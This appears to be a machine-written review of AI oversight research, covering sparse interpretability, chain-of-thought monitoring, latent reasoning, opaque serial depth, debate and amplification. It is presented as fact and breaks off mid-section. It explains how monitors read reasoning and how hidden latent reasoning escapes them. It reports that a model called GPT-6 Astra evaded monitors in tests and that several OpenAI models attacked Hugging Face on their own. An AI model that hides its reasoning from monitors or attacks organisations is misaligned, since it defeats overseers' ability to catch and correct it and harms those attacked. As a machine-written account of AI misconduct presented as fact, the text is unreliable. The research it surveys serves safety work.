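Sparse autoencoders are an older approach. By mid-2024 researchers had applied them to models with billions of weights. An autoencoder is a separate network that learns to copy a model's activations *x* through a much wider layer in which only a few units may be active:

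$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,\text{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The matrix *W*_enc spreads the activations over thousands of units, TopK keeps the strongest few and sets the others to zero, and *W*_dec rebuilds the original activations from what remains. Researchers hope that each unit, called a feature, stands for one concept.

Autoencoders leave the model unchanged, but the features they learn may not be the ones it uses. Korznikov and colleagues tested this on a sparse model whose neurons they knew, since nobody knows the true features of an ordinary model. They measured how closely the learned features matched the direction of the true ones, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Autoencoders scored 0.47. Transcoders, which learn to predict a layer's output from its input instead of copying the output, scored 0.71. Barez and colleagues add that autoencoder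 features can vary between training runs, and that simple classifiers trained on labelled examples often detect a known concept better.

Attribution graphs, which researchers at Anthropic introduced in 2025, combine such features into an explanation of a single answer. The researchers replace a model's blocks of neurons with transcoders that can write to several layers, then calculate how strongly each active feature contributed to later features and to the output. This works on large commercial models, but each graph covers only one prompt, takes the attention patterns as given, and describes a replacement that only approximates the original model.

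Work from the past year has cut the computation that analysis needs:

- Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, split a dense weight matrix into a product of two sparse ones. Each intermediate unit then reads from a few inputs and writes to a few outputs. The method matched transcoders in accuracy with less than 1 percent of the data. It worked on single matrices in a model with 27 billion weights, and on all 48 attention and neuron matrices of the smallest GPT-2 at once.
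- *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) reports further training of existing models until their attention heads used only 0.22 percent of the possible links between tokens in GPT-2, and 0.44 percent in the open model OLMo. The loss rose only from 3.48 to about 3.50 and from 2.25 to about 2.29. This makes attention readable at almost no loss of capability, but leaves the neurons as tangled as before.
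- Arora, Wu and colleagues, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, a paper at the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, found that the neurons of ordinary models describe a computation about as sparsely as autoencoder features do. If so, researchers can trace some circuits without training a second network at all.

The last result also weakens the case for sparse training a little, because ordinary networks may be less tangled than the superposition argument suggests.

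### Whether the circuit is the real mechanism

A safety argument based on a circuit assumes that the network works the way the circuit does. Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, tested this assumption. He trained his own sparse models on simple stories and mostly confirmed that their circuits are smaller than those of dense models. Then he applied the pruning method to a nonsense task, predicting "is" after a sentence about a man and "when" after one about a woman. Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did this with more than 95 percent accuracy, while the circuit for choosing the right pronoun took about 10. The original model had no reason to contain a mechanism for the nonsense task. With enough nodes to choose from, pruning can apparently freeze just the ones whose absence pushes the output in the desired direction.

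Drori found the same problem on a real task. In sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", the model has to continue with "him", which refers to Leo. He pruned on sentences in which the two people had different genders, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the pronoun that doesn't match the second person's gender. On sentences with two people of the same gender, the original model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81 percent. Many of the pruned circuits gave it almost none because they used a shortcut that the original model did not rely on.

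Drori blames the pruning method, not sparse training. He also froze parts at zero instead of at their average, which produced smaller circuits, but he later suspected that averages would have been more faithful. With averages, pronoun circuits would have needed about 100 nodes. It is still unclear whether sparse models would keep their sixteenfold advantage under a stricter test.

Comparisons between models are also fragile. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained dense and sparse models to predict steps in simple Lean proofs. A dense and a sparse model appeared to rely on many of the same attention heads when a fixed rule broke ties between equally important heads, but the overlap fell sharply when ties were broken at random. The plan to study a small sparse model and apply the lessons to a large dense one depends on being able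 to tell when two networks share a mechanism.

### How much remains unread

Circuits explain chosen tasks, but Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) asked how many individual weights people could understand across everything a model does. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, they set one weight to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed. A language model then wrote a short rule for when the weight matters, such as "the token is *import* or *from*". The weight passed if the rule accounted for at least 75 percent of its effect on new text and the opposite rule accounted for at most 25 percent.

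The table shows the share of nonzero weights that passed on one new sample of text, and the share that passed reliably across ten.

| Model | One sample | Ten samples |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model, Python code | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model, simple stories | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model, simple stories | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary dense model | 5.0% | 0.4% |

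The ICML 2026 abstract of *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* gives more generous figures, 17 to 35 percent for sparse models and 5 to 9 percent for dense ones. The gap widens under the stricter test because most of the dense models' successes are due to chance. Sparse training makes single weights easier to interpret, but about 85 percent of the nonzero weights in the best model still lack a reliable rule, and a rule describes only when a weight matters, not what it computes. Some of the remaining weights may be understandable in ways the method can't express, since most of its rules depend on only one or two neighbouring tokens.

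Barez and colleagues estimate that a circuit typically explains 60 to 80 percent of the variation in the behaviour it describes. That may be enough to repair a known fault, such as the miscounted brackets. But a developer who wants to rule out deception needs to know that nothing in the unexplained 20 to 40 percent produces it, and a circuit for some other behaviour cannot show that.

The mechanisms that matter most are also far larger than the ones people have interpreted. In a comment on leogao's post, Kokotajlo asked how the method would scale to the circuitry behind a model's high-level goals, which presumably involves much more than two neurons and two attention channels. Gao and colleagues expect circuits for complex behaviour to be extremely large even on optimistic assumptions, so other AI systems might have to interpret them. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse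 circuits* (2025) calls the work "a very ambitious bet" and contrasts it with monitoring a model's written reasoning, which is useful now but may stop working.

Bridging only deception or refusals, as proposed, would avoid much of the computation. But researchers would need examples of the behaviour to train the bridges on, and the analysis could miss a model that deceives only in situations those examples don't cover, just as an ordinary test could.

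## Written reasoning and hidden reasoning in language models

Current language models write out much of their reasoning, so people can check some of what a model is doing without analyzing its weights. Given a hard question, a model first writes a chain of thought, the text in which it works towards an answer. Developers can have a second model, called a monitor, read that text for signs of cheating or deception.

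A model could also do multi-step reasoning in its internal numbers without writing it down. Researchers often call this latent reasoning "neuralese". If latent reasoning reaches the same answers with less computation, developers have a reason to move away from reasoning in text.

### Why text is readable, and why it is slow

In each pass, a transformer moves information up through its layers and chooses one token at the top. Frontier models probably have about 100 layers, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese*. Each layer can only build on the layers below it, so a single pass allows a limited number of sequential steps. When a question needs more steps, the model writes down an intermediate result and reads it back in at the bottom of the next pass.

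Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, point out that information in a transformer can move up the layers and, through attention, forwards along the text. It can return from the top layer to the bottom only as a chosen token. Long enough chains of reasoning therefore have to pass through text.

People can understand a language model's chain of thought because the model learned to write by predicting human writing, so its words mean roughly what they mean to us. Later training rewards the model for correct answers, whatever the reasoning looks like. Brown-Cohen and colleagues think this later training has so far shaped the chain of thought less than human writing has, but that much more of it could make the text harder to understand.

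Reasoning through written text is also slow. One of their test models has a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens and represents each token internally with 2,048 numbers. Choosing a token conveys at most about 17 bits of information. If each internal number takes 16 bits, the internal representation takes 32,768 bits, or about 1,900 times as much. Most of those bits are probably not useful, so this ratio is an upper limit on how much information the model loses by writing a token. The model also needs a complete pass for every token, including commas.

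### Coconut and its successors

*Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (2024), by Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues at Meta, describes a system called Coconut that reasons without choosing a word at each step. An ordinary model turns the numbers from its last layer into a token, but Coconut feeds them straight back into the first layer. After a set number of these latent steps, it switches to text and writes the answer.

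Hao and colleagues began training with written solutions. They replaced the first written step with latent steps, then the first two, and so on until no written reasoning remained. This training is hard to run efficiently on modern chips. A model learning from a written example can process all the example's tokens at once because the whole text already exists, but Coconut must finish each latent step before starting the next.

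They tested the method on GPT-2. The table shows accuracy and the average number of tokens and latent steps that the model needed.

| Task | Answer at once | Written reasoning | Coconut |
|---|---|---|---|
| School maths (GSM8K) | 16.5%, 2.2 steps | 42.9%, 25.0 steps | 34.1%, 8.2 steps |
| Logic puzzles (ProsQA) | 76.7%, 8.2 steps | 77.5%, 49.4 steps | 97.0%, 14.2 steps |

On the logic puzzles, written reasoning took about 3.5 times as many steps as Coconut and gave worse answers. On school maths, Coconut used a third of the steps but scored 8.8 percentage points below written reasoning's 42.9 percent. Overhead compares designs at equal capability, so the maths result doesn't show that written reasoning has an overhead of 3. GPT-2 is also tiny by current standards, and neither result is much of a guide to how much computation a frontier developer would save with hidden reasoning.

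*LaTER* (2026) addresses a weakness of purely latent reasoning, which can lose accuracy on hard tests such as MATH-500 and AIME, a maths exam for strong secondary-school students, when a problem requires exact work with symbols, explicit checking or an answer in a set format. The model first explores the problem in a limited number of latent steps. It then writes an ordinary chain of thought to verify the result, with the internal numbers from the latent steps still available. A version trained to make this switch had a better balance of accuracy and computation on maths, coding and knowledge tests. A monitor could still read the model's written checking, but that text would leave out much of the search that produced the idea.

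*Hybrid Reasoning Agents* (2026) describes a system that alternates between text and latent steps and carries both over from one turn of a task to the next.

### How OpenAI measures monitorability

To know what written reasoning is worth, developers need to measure how much a monitor learns from it. Monitorability is how accurately an observer can predict a stated property of a model's behaviour from what the model produces. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes 13 evaluations in 24 test environments, of three types:

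- In an intervention test, researchers change something in the prompt, for example by adding a hint, and the monitor has to work out whether the change influenced the answer.
- In a process test, a problem has only a few possible solutions, such as a proof that needs one of two theorems, and the monitor has to identify which one the model used.
- In an outcome test, the monitor has to predict a measurable property of the result, such as whether the model cheated on a coding task.

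The score is the true positive rate multiplied by the true negative rate. If a monitor catches 80 percent of the cases that have the property and clears 90 percent of those that don't, it scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. A perfect monitor scores 1. An observer who flags cases at random with probability *p* scores *p*(1 − *p*), which peaks at 0.25 when *p* is one half. Because the rates are multiplied, a monitor that never raises an alarm scores 0, even if only one answer in a hundred involves cheating and the monitor is therefore right 99 percent of the time.

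OpenAI calls the score g-mean². In *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) released the code for computing it, along with most of the test data, so other developers can run the same tests.

The main finding is that models that reason for longer are easier to monitor. In almost every setting, a monitor that read the chain of thought did far better than one that saw only the model's actions and final answers. However, monitorability was very low on a test of whether models tell users what they want to hear. Giving the monitor more time to reason generally helped, especially when it could read the chain of thought.

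OpenAI also checked whether reinforcement learning, the training that rewards correct answers, reduces monitorability. In two of its frontier training runs, monitorability rose early and then changed little. Two runs are a small sample, and OpenAI does not rule out a decline at much larger scales.

### The monitorability tax

Larger models can do more between words because they use more computation on each token. To see how this affects monitoring, OpenAI trained models across a hundredfold range of pretraining compute (the computation used to learn to predict text). It gave each model the same further training in maths, science and coding, and ran each at several levels of reasoning effort, which controls how long the model reasons.

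A small model reasoning for longer could match a large model reasoning briefly and was easier to monitor, but it used more inference compute. OpenAI calls this extra compute a monitorability tax, and also uses the term for a small loss of capability.

Suppose the large model uses 10 units of computation per token and the small one uses 2. The large model writes 1,000 tokens, uses 10,000 units and scores 70 percent on a test. The small model needs 8,000 tokens to reach 70 percent, which takes 16,000 units, so its overhead is 1.6. With the same 16,000 units, the large model could write 1,600 tokens and might score 73 percent, in which case the tax at equal computation would be three percentage points of accuracy.

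In this example the tax applies to every question, whereas engineers can reuse a proof or a circuit. Users may also wait longer because the small model writes eight times as many tokens, and OpenAI did not include waiting time in its comparison. The monitor also has eight times as much text to read.

OpenAI trained each model only once, and its medium-sized model was noticeably out of line with the others, so some of the pattern could be chance. OpenAI also measured capability on the same kinds of task it used in training, so the gap might be different on unfamiliar tasks.

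Developers can limit the extra computation by using it on only some answers. OpenAI found that asking a model follow-up questions about its answer, while its earlier reasoning is still available to it, makes the model easier to monitor, especially if it reasoned only briefly the first time. Most of the gain came from the chain of thought the model wrote in response, not from its replies. If a developer asked five follow-up questions about 2 percent of answers, and each took as much computation as the original answer, total computation would rise by 10 percent.

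Another option is to train models to reason in ways that are easier to monitor. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra training stage that rewards a model when its chain of thought is informative about its output. The reward is computed without a monitor, so the model does not learn to satisfy one. The stage was tested on three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor, and monitorability improved in all three. In one of them, earlier training had caused the problem by compressing the reasoning. This approach would replace part of the extra computation needed each time a model runs with a fixed amount during training. It doesn't help if the model saved computation by compressing its reasoning and the extra stage makes the reasoning long again.

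### Opaque serial depth

The December 2025 tests require a trained model. Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose a measure, opaque serial depth, that developers can calculate from a system's design before training it. It is the length of the longest chain of calculations, each depending on the one before, that the system can carry out without producing an intermediate result that people can read.

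Multiplying two numbers counts as one step, and so does applying a simple function to one number. Adding *n* numbers counts as log₂ *n* steps, rounded up, because a computer can add them in pairs at the same time. For example, adding four numbers takes two steps and adding eight takes three.

Their example is a network with one input, two layers of four neurons and one output. Each neuron sets negative values to zero.

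1. The first layer multiplies the input by a weight (1) and removes negative values (1), which makes 2.
2. The second layer multiplies (1), adds four numbers (2) and removes negative values (1), which makes 4.
3. The output multiplies (1) and adds four numbers (2), which makes 3.

The total is 2 + 4 + 3 = 9. Doubling both layers to eight neurons gives the second layer four times as many weights but adds only one step to each sum, for a total of 11. If the original network runs ten times in a row, with each output becoming the next input, the opaque depth is still 9 when people can read the value that passes between runs, but 90 when they can't.

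Real models follow the same pattern. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate an upper limit of 4,490 for the version of Google's Gemma 3 with about 1 billion weights, and 11,662 for the version with 27 billion. A model 27 times larger is therefore only about 2.6 times deeper. The designs differ much more from one another than the sizes do:

- In a standard transformer, the longest unreadable path is one pass through the layers.
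- In a recurrent network, which passes hidden numbers from each token to the next, the path can also run along the text. With 100 layers and 1,000 tokens, it has up to 1,100 stages.
- With latent reasoning as in Coconut, the path runs through every layer again at every step. With 100 layers and 1,000 latent steps, it has 100,000 stages.
- If a model can store unreadable memories and build on them in later conversations, the depth has no limit.

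These figures are upper limits, because the formal definition uses the shallowest circuit of reasonable size that computes the same thing as the network, and finding that circuit is impractical. An automatic calculator that Brown-Cohen and colleagues released takes a few seconds and gives results about 28 percent higher than their hand calculations. It also gave a lower depth for a mixture-of-experts model, in which only some of the weights process each token, than for an ordinary model that uses a similar number of weights per token. Mixture-of-experts designs are popular because they save computation, so efficient designs don't always allow more hidden reasoning.

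The result depends on what counts as readable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest asking whether people can answer questions about the model's reasoning from a given point in the computation alone, or whether training pushed the model to imitate human text there. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026), from the safety research group Redwood Research, sets a fixed rule to avoid case-by-case judgment. A step counts as readable if it produces ordinary tokens whose meanings the model learned from human material, which excludes invented symbols and blends of several words.

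This rule still counts the chain of thought as readable even if training turns it into gibberish. The rule limits only how much a model can do without writing, so developers have to check separately whether the writing makes sense. Sheffield and colleagues accept this limitation in exchange for a measure that ordinary training methods can't change.

The version of the paper on Redwood Research's website gives an approximate formula for a standard transformer:

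$$\text{depth} \approx \text{layers} \times \left(4\lceil\log_2(\text{width})\rceil + \lceil\log_2(\text{length})\rceil + 17\right)$$

Width is the number of internal values per token, and length is the number of tokens the model can take in. An imaginary model with 100 layers, a width of 8,192 and a length of about a million tokens would have a depth of 8,900, because each layer adds 4 × 13 + 20 + 17 = 89. If the same model reasoned for 1,000 latent steps, its depth would be 8.9 million. The deepest open-weight model that reasons in text has a depth below 17,000.

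Text between latent steps does not reset the count of those steps if the hidden numbers remain available. A system like the one in *Hybrid Reasoning Agents*, which keeps its latent steps in memory from turn to turn, would therefore get deeper with each turn, however much text it wrote in between.

The measure has faults. Redwood Research reports that DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight Chinese model, has a misleadingly high depth because it performs long sequences of very small calculations. Brown-Cohen and colleagues add that a readable snapshot is not in itself an explanation. A chain of thought usually lays out an argument, but a system that revises a whole page of text at once could have the same depth while being much harder to follow.

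### A proposal for disclosure

Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) recommends that AI companies publish the rough distribution of opaque serial depth across all their models near the frontier, including internal prototypes at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier. A company would probably express each depth as a multiple of an open-weight model's depth, so that outsiders could interpret it.

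Outside experts would verify the figures without needing to see the designs. Redwood Research suggests that these experts interview employees, who could also contact the experts if a published figure was wrong. About every six months, companies would also test how monitorable their models are and give outside experts the unredacted results. Each company would also publish a policy that states which designs it considers risky, what evidence would show that such a design is safe, and how it plans to trade performance against monitorability.

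The calculation takes almost no computation. The drawback for companies is that they give competitors hints about their designs, but Redwood Research argues that the public interest justifies this.

### What is known about GPT-6 Astra

The proposal appeared a week after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. On 1 September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that the new model used recurrent depth, also called a looped transformer. Such a model runs some of its layers several times before it chooses a token.

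Looping is a much smaller step toward hidden reasoning than Coconut, because the model still writes text after every pass. If a developer replaces 120 layers with 60 layers that run twice, the depth and the arithmetic per token stay about the same, and the model has about half as many weights to store. The developer can then raise the number of loops, but running the whole network *k* times per token multiplies both the depth and the arithmetic per token by *k*. This saves computation only if the model writes much less text or performs as well as a much larger model. With two loops and 60 percent fewer tokens, for example, the total arithmetic would be 2 × 0.4 = 0.8 of the original.

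Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, did not deny that Astra uses the technique, but said the depth of its computation "is within a factor of two of GPT-4", a model from 2023 (Hashim, 2026, *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*). If so, Astra still has to write down much of its reasoning. Redwood Research would consider even a doubling significant, because it would match years of ordinary growth in depth. A doubling would still be small compared with the amount by which Coconut multiplies depth.

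OpenAI's tests show that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its chain of thought, and that it sometimes evaded OpenAI's monitors in tests that instructed it to. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the model card, which describes "significantly lower" monitorability than Sol's at most output lengths, so the drop isn't just a result of Astra writing less.

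OpenAI also reports that Astra behaves better than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. This is reassuring to the extent that the flags were based on Astra's actions. If some depended on reading its reasoning, a less monitorable model would receive fewer flags even if it behaved no better.

Other researchers measured how much Astra can do without writing out its reasoning. *Think Fast*, a study of earlier models, estimated the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that a model has a 50% chance of completing without a chain of thought. Using data up to April 2026, its median forecast was that this length would pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts Astra at probably 15 to 40 minutes already. It also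 gives a wider range of 8 minutes to an hour, because Astra solved nearly everything in the test set. The UK AI Security Institute's estimate for maths alone is 30 minutes.

Astra did especially well on puzzles that need many steps in sequence, as one would expect of a deeper model. But depth may not be the whole explanation. Tomek Korbak, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, attributed the fall in monitorability to greater intelligence, not to changes in architecture, according to Gizmodo. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), which he co-wrote, found evidence for both causes. Models did more unwritten reasoning when they were better at predicting text after pretraining, and also after some architectural changes. The paper predicts that models will become harder to monitor as they become more intelligent. In *Hillclimbing perplexity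 is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects further evidence that models that predict text better can also do more reasoning without writing it down, and asks every frontier developer to publish this relationship for its own models, as OpenAI has.

The effect of better pretraining on readability matters more for the overhead than looping does. If looping were the only problem, developers could keep their models' reasoning readable by giving up one source of efficiency. But if better pretraining also makes reasoning harder to read, they would have to use smaller models that reason for longer, which takes more computation on each use. OpenAI calls this extra computation the monitorability tax.

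Outsiders know much less about other companies' models. Redwood Research does not know the depth of any closed model, but would be surprised if one were more than twice as deep as the deepest open one. Sheffield and colleagues find that the depth of open-weight models has grown slowly in recent years. Kimi-K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, is a partial exception. It has unusually high depth per layer because it passes some hidden numbers from one position in the text to the next. Redwood Research finds this somewhat concerning.

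### Whether efficiency will win

In July 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the UK AI Security Institute and several other organisations published *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025). The paper describes written reasoning as a new and fragile opportunity for AI safety and recommends that developers study how to preserve it. Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that the 2025 paper's co-authors included people on both sides of the argument over Astra fourteen months later. Pachocki was a co-author, as was Ryan Greenblatt, the chief scientist at Redwood Research, who wrote that the reported change, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date".

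People who expect a shift to hidden reasoning point first to cost. Kahn (2026) reports in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed* that looping can reduce the computing power needed for each prompt at a time when many businesses complain about the price of frontier models, though he gives no figure for the saving. Several experts told him they worried less about Astra itself than about other companies following and extending its precedent. RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI навчила Astra думати інакше*, a summary of the original report, adds that Anthropic and Google DeepMind have discussed similar methods. Once a company has a looped model, it can also add depth gradually, so there may never be an obvious point to stop.

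The case against a full transition to latent reasoning rests partly on performance. Latent reasoning is still less accurate where exactness matters, which is why LaTER returns to text, and training with long latent chains is slow. Developers could also have built deeper models for years, but they mostly added sequential computation by letting models write more, so text can't have been a very inefficient way to add it.

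They also need the text themselves. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, told Kahn that reading chains of thought was one of the few ways OpenAI and outside evaluators could work out what happened in July 2026, when several of OpenAI's models attacked the AI company Hugging Face on their own. OpenAI monitors full chains of thought when it uses Astra internally, and it monitors all external use in which Astra can operate tools, which it says has a "significant compute cost". OpenAI therefore has an interest in the text staying informative. According to Gizmodo, OpenAI promises in Astra's system card not to accept a loss of monitoring "beyond a limit", without specifying the limit.

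On this evidence, a complete switch to Coconut-style reasoning looks unlikely soon. Models seem much more likely to shift gradually, through moderate loops, short latent phases before the text, and base models that need to write less. Each of these changes saves some computation and removes only part of what a monitor can read, so a rule against "hidden reasoning" would be hard to apply without a measure such as opaque serial depth.

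### Reading latent reasoning

Hidden reasoning would matter less if people could translate it into words. The simplest method applies a model's own output step to its internal numbers to see which words they are closest to. Hao and colleagues applied this to one of Coconut's latent steps on a maths problem and found an intermediate result among the most likely tokens. *Hybrid Reasoning Agents* reports that its system can show every latent step as readable pseudo-text, and that in examples this text fits with the surrounding written reasoning and tool use.

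Pseudo-text that fits its context is weak evidence that latent steps are readable, because it could sound plausible and still omit what determined the answer. OpenAI uses a stronger test, in which a monitor has to predict something about the model's behaviour that the researchers already know. If a monitor reading pseudo-text scored as well on this test as one reading a written chain of thought, latent steps could count as readable, and their opaque depth would fall back to that of a single pass.

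Google DeepMind researchers studied DiffusionGemma, a model that refines a whole block of text over several rounds and passes hidden numbers from one round to the next. They argue that researchers can often use interpretability tools to find out what those numbers represent. Redwood Research thinks this work is worthwhile but doubts that it can fully replace a written chain of thought, and predicts that the tools will become less effective as models grow. If Redwood is right, a developer who moves reasoning out of text would save inference compute but have to use some of the savings to interpret the hidden reasoning, and the interpretation would be less reliable than a written chain of thought.

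## Debate and amplification, which split work so that people can check it

A person can read every word of a model's reasoning on a hard question and still be unable to tell whether the answer is right. In 2018, researchers at OpenAI proposed two training methods for such questions, amplification and debate. Both break a question into pieces small enough for a person to judge.

### Amplification and distillation

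Paul Christiano's method, iterated distillation and amplification, trains a model on questions that nobody can answer or grade alone. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) describe it in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*. Each round has two stages:

1. In amplification, a person splits a question into subquestions, copies of the current model answer them, and the person combines the results into an answer.
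2. In distillation, a new model learns to give the same answer in one step, without the subquestions. It then replaces the old model, and the next round begins.

At first the model answers at random, so it can learn to answer only the questions that a person can answer unaided. The person can then use its help on slightly harder questions, and the model learns to answer these too. Nobody has to grade the answer to a whole hard question. For instance, someone who wants to know the largest risks in a hundred-page design document could ask the model about each part without reading all of it. To save people's time, Christiano and colleagues train a second model to imitate the person's share of the work.

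### From 781 calls to one

Suppose a question splits into 5 subquestions, each of those splits into 5 more, and so on for four levels below the first question. If each question takes one call, meaning one run of the model, the answer takes

$$1 + 5 + 25 + 125 + 625 = 781 \text{ calls}$$

A fifth level would bring the total to 3,906 calls. If an ordinary model could answer equally well in one call, the four-level tree would use 781 times as many.

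Distillation moves most of this computation into training. Each training example takes 6 calls, one for the main question and 5 for the subquestions. If the starting model can answer only questions that need no splitting, the first round trains it to match a tree of 6 calls, the second a tree of 31, the third a tree of 156 and the fourth the full tree of 781. With 100,000 training questions per round, the four rounds take 2.4 million calls, and every later answer takes one. Running the full tree for every question would take more calls than distillation after about 3,100 questions. Over a billion questions, training adds about 0.2 percent to the number of calls. This count leaves out the computation for adjusting the model's weights.

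Christiano and colleagues compared how much computation amplification and direct training on correct answers required. They used five small algorithmic tasks, such as finding the distance between two points in a network of 64. Amplification took modestly more training steps and about twice as much computation per question, because the system had to generate the answers it learned from. The multiple was 2 rather than 6 partly because the model read the background to a problem once and reused that work for every subquestion. Direct training needed tens of millions of correct answers, whereas amplification needed tens of thousands of examples of how to split a question and combine the results.

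Distillation reduces computation at use only if the model learns to produce the answers directly, not just to split problems. *Recursive Language Models* (2025) illustrates this with a method that is not a safety measure. A model with 8 billion weights learned from a much larger one how to call itself on parts of a problem. Training took only 48 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip, but the finished model still makes those calls whenever it needs them.

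### What distillation may lose

The distilled model may work differently from the tree. Christiano and colleagues discard the tree after training and expect the model to find its own methods, because solving a problem in separate parts can be much less efficient than considering it as a whole. This flexibility helps performance but removes the steps that people could check. A model might match the tree on the training questions and still behave differently on new ones.

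Developers could rerun the full tree on a sample of answers. Checking one answer in 1,000 would add 0.78 calls per answer, bringing the total to about 1.8 times the computation needed without checks. Checking one in 10,000 would add about 8 percent but catch fewer failures.

The tree can also give a wrong answer. If all 781 answers must be right and each has an independent 99.9 percent chance of being right, the whole tree is right only 46 percent of the time. People would have to split questions so that some answers check others, which takes more calls. The experiments do not show whether people can do this, because a hand-written program split the questions.

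### Whether amplification can be competitive

Kokotajlo thought in 2020 that amplification would be decently date-competitive, meaning available about as soon as competing approaches, but less competitive on cost and performance. He called this a "hot take" and gave no calculation. He also thought the extra cost would matter little if the first project to pass some threshold gained a decisive lead, since that project could probably attract enough investment to pay for it.

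AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano* describes Christiano as relatively optimistic about amplification. He argues that the method restricts only how a model learns. The finished model can have any architecture and answers in one call. Training on the small tasks was almost as fast as training on correct answers, which developers would not have for the tasks that matter most. The method also resembles the training of AlphaZero, which learned to play Go at a superhuman level by imitating its own search. But the rules of Go determined who won AlphaZero's games, while amplification relies only on people's judgment about how to split tasks and combine the answers.

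The arithmetic supports Christiano's view of how much computation is needed, but Kokotajlo's doubt about performance is harder to answer. An unrestricted model might learn from results something that no tree of human-sized steps can reach. If so, the distilled model would fall short however much computation it used.

### Debate

In *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), two models answer the same question and then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information, and training rewards each model for winning.

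Irving and colleagues illustrate this with a question about where to go on holiday. One model, Alice, suggests Alaska, and the other, Bob, suggests Bali. Alice replies that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate continues until one side has no reply that could change the judge's mind.

A debate can be short because it follows a single line of argument. In the tree of 781 questions, it would visit five, one at each level. The judge can trust this path only if a mistake elsewhere would have led the debaters to choose a different one. The method therefore depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues treat as a question to be tested by experiment.

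The debate is needed only in training. The finished model can state its answer without a debate, so the inference overhead could be close to 1. Irving and colleagues hope that the debaters will become about as strong as AI trained without safety measures.

In the one experiment in "AI Safety via Debate", the judge was an image classifier that could see only 6 pixels of a handwritten digit. It named the digit correctly 59.4 percent of the time when the pixels were chosen at random, and 88.9 percent when two debaters took turns choosing which pixels to reveal.

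### How much a weak judge can decide

Irving and colleagues also compare debate with results from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them. Their judge runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than a power of the problem's size. Alone, it can solve the problems in the class P. If a model may propose a solution for it to check, it can decide the class NP, which is thought to be larger. If two models argue for a polynomial number of turns and both play as well as possible, the judge can decide everything in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with polynomial memory and no limit on time.

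The proof uses the fact that any problem in PSPACE can be written as a game of alternating moves:

$$\exists x_0\, \forall x_1\, \exists x_2 \cdots H(q, x_0, x_1, x_2, \ldots)$$

Here *q* is the question, the *x*'s are the debaters' statements and *H* is the judge's verdict. Alice is right if she can choose an opening statement, and then an answer to each reply Bob might make, that lead the judge to accept.

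Suppose the question is how many prime numbers are below 2^100. Alice gives a total and a count for each half of the range. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half must be wrong too, and Bob points to that half. Alice then splits it in the same way. After 100 rounds only one number is left, and the judge can quickly check whether it is prime. The judge has done about 100 additions and one primality test, although the range contains about 1.3 × 10^30 numbers.

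But an honest Alice has to know the correct counts. For numbers of this size, the fastest method that Irving and colleagues cite takes roughly 2^50 steps (about 10^15). Their theorem assumes that both debaters have unlimited computation, so it limits only the judge's work.

A later theorem, in *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026), is instead about how much the judge must read. The paper breaks a calculation into gates, simple operations that each combine two bits. Alice writes down the result of every gate, and Bob points to one that he says is wrong. For a calculation with 2^20 gates, about a million, the judge reads 20 bits to learn which gate Bob means and 3 more to check it. For every problem that efficient debate can decide, the number of bits the judge must read is roughly proportional to the logarithm of the problem's size. This saves human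 time, which is often the most expensive resource, but Alice still has to calculate and write a million results. The theorem again assumes all-powerful debaters.

### Obfuscated arguments

*Debate update*, by Barnes and Christiano, describes a problem for limited debaters. When people debated physics questions, a dishonest debater could often construct an argument that both sides knew was wrong, but neither could find the mistake.

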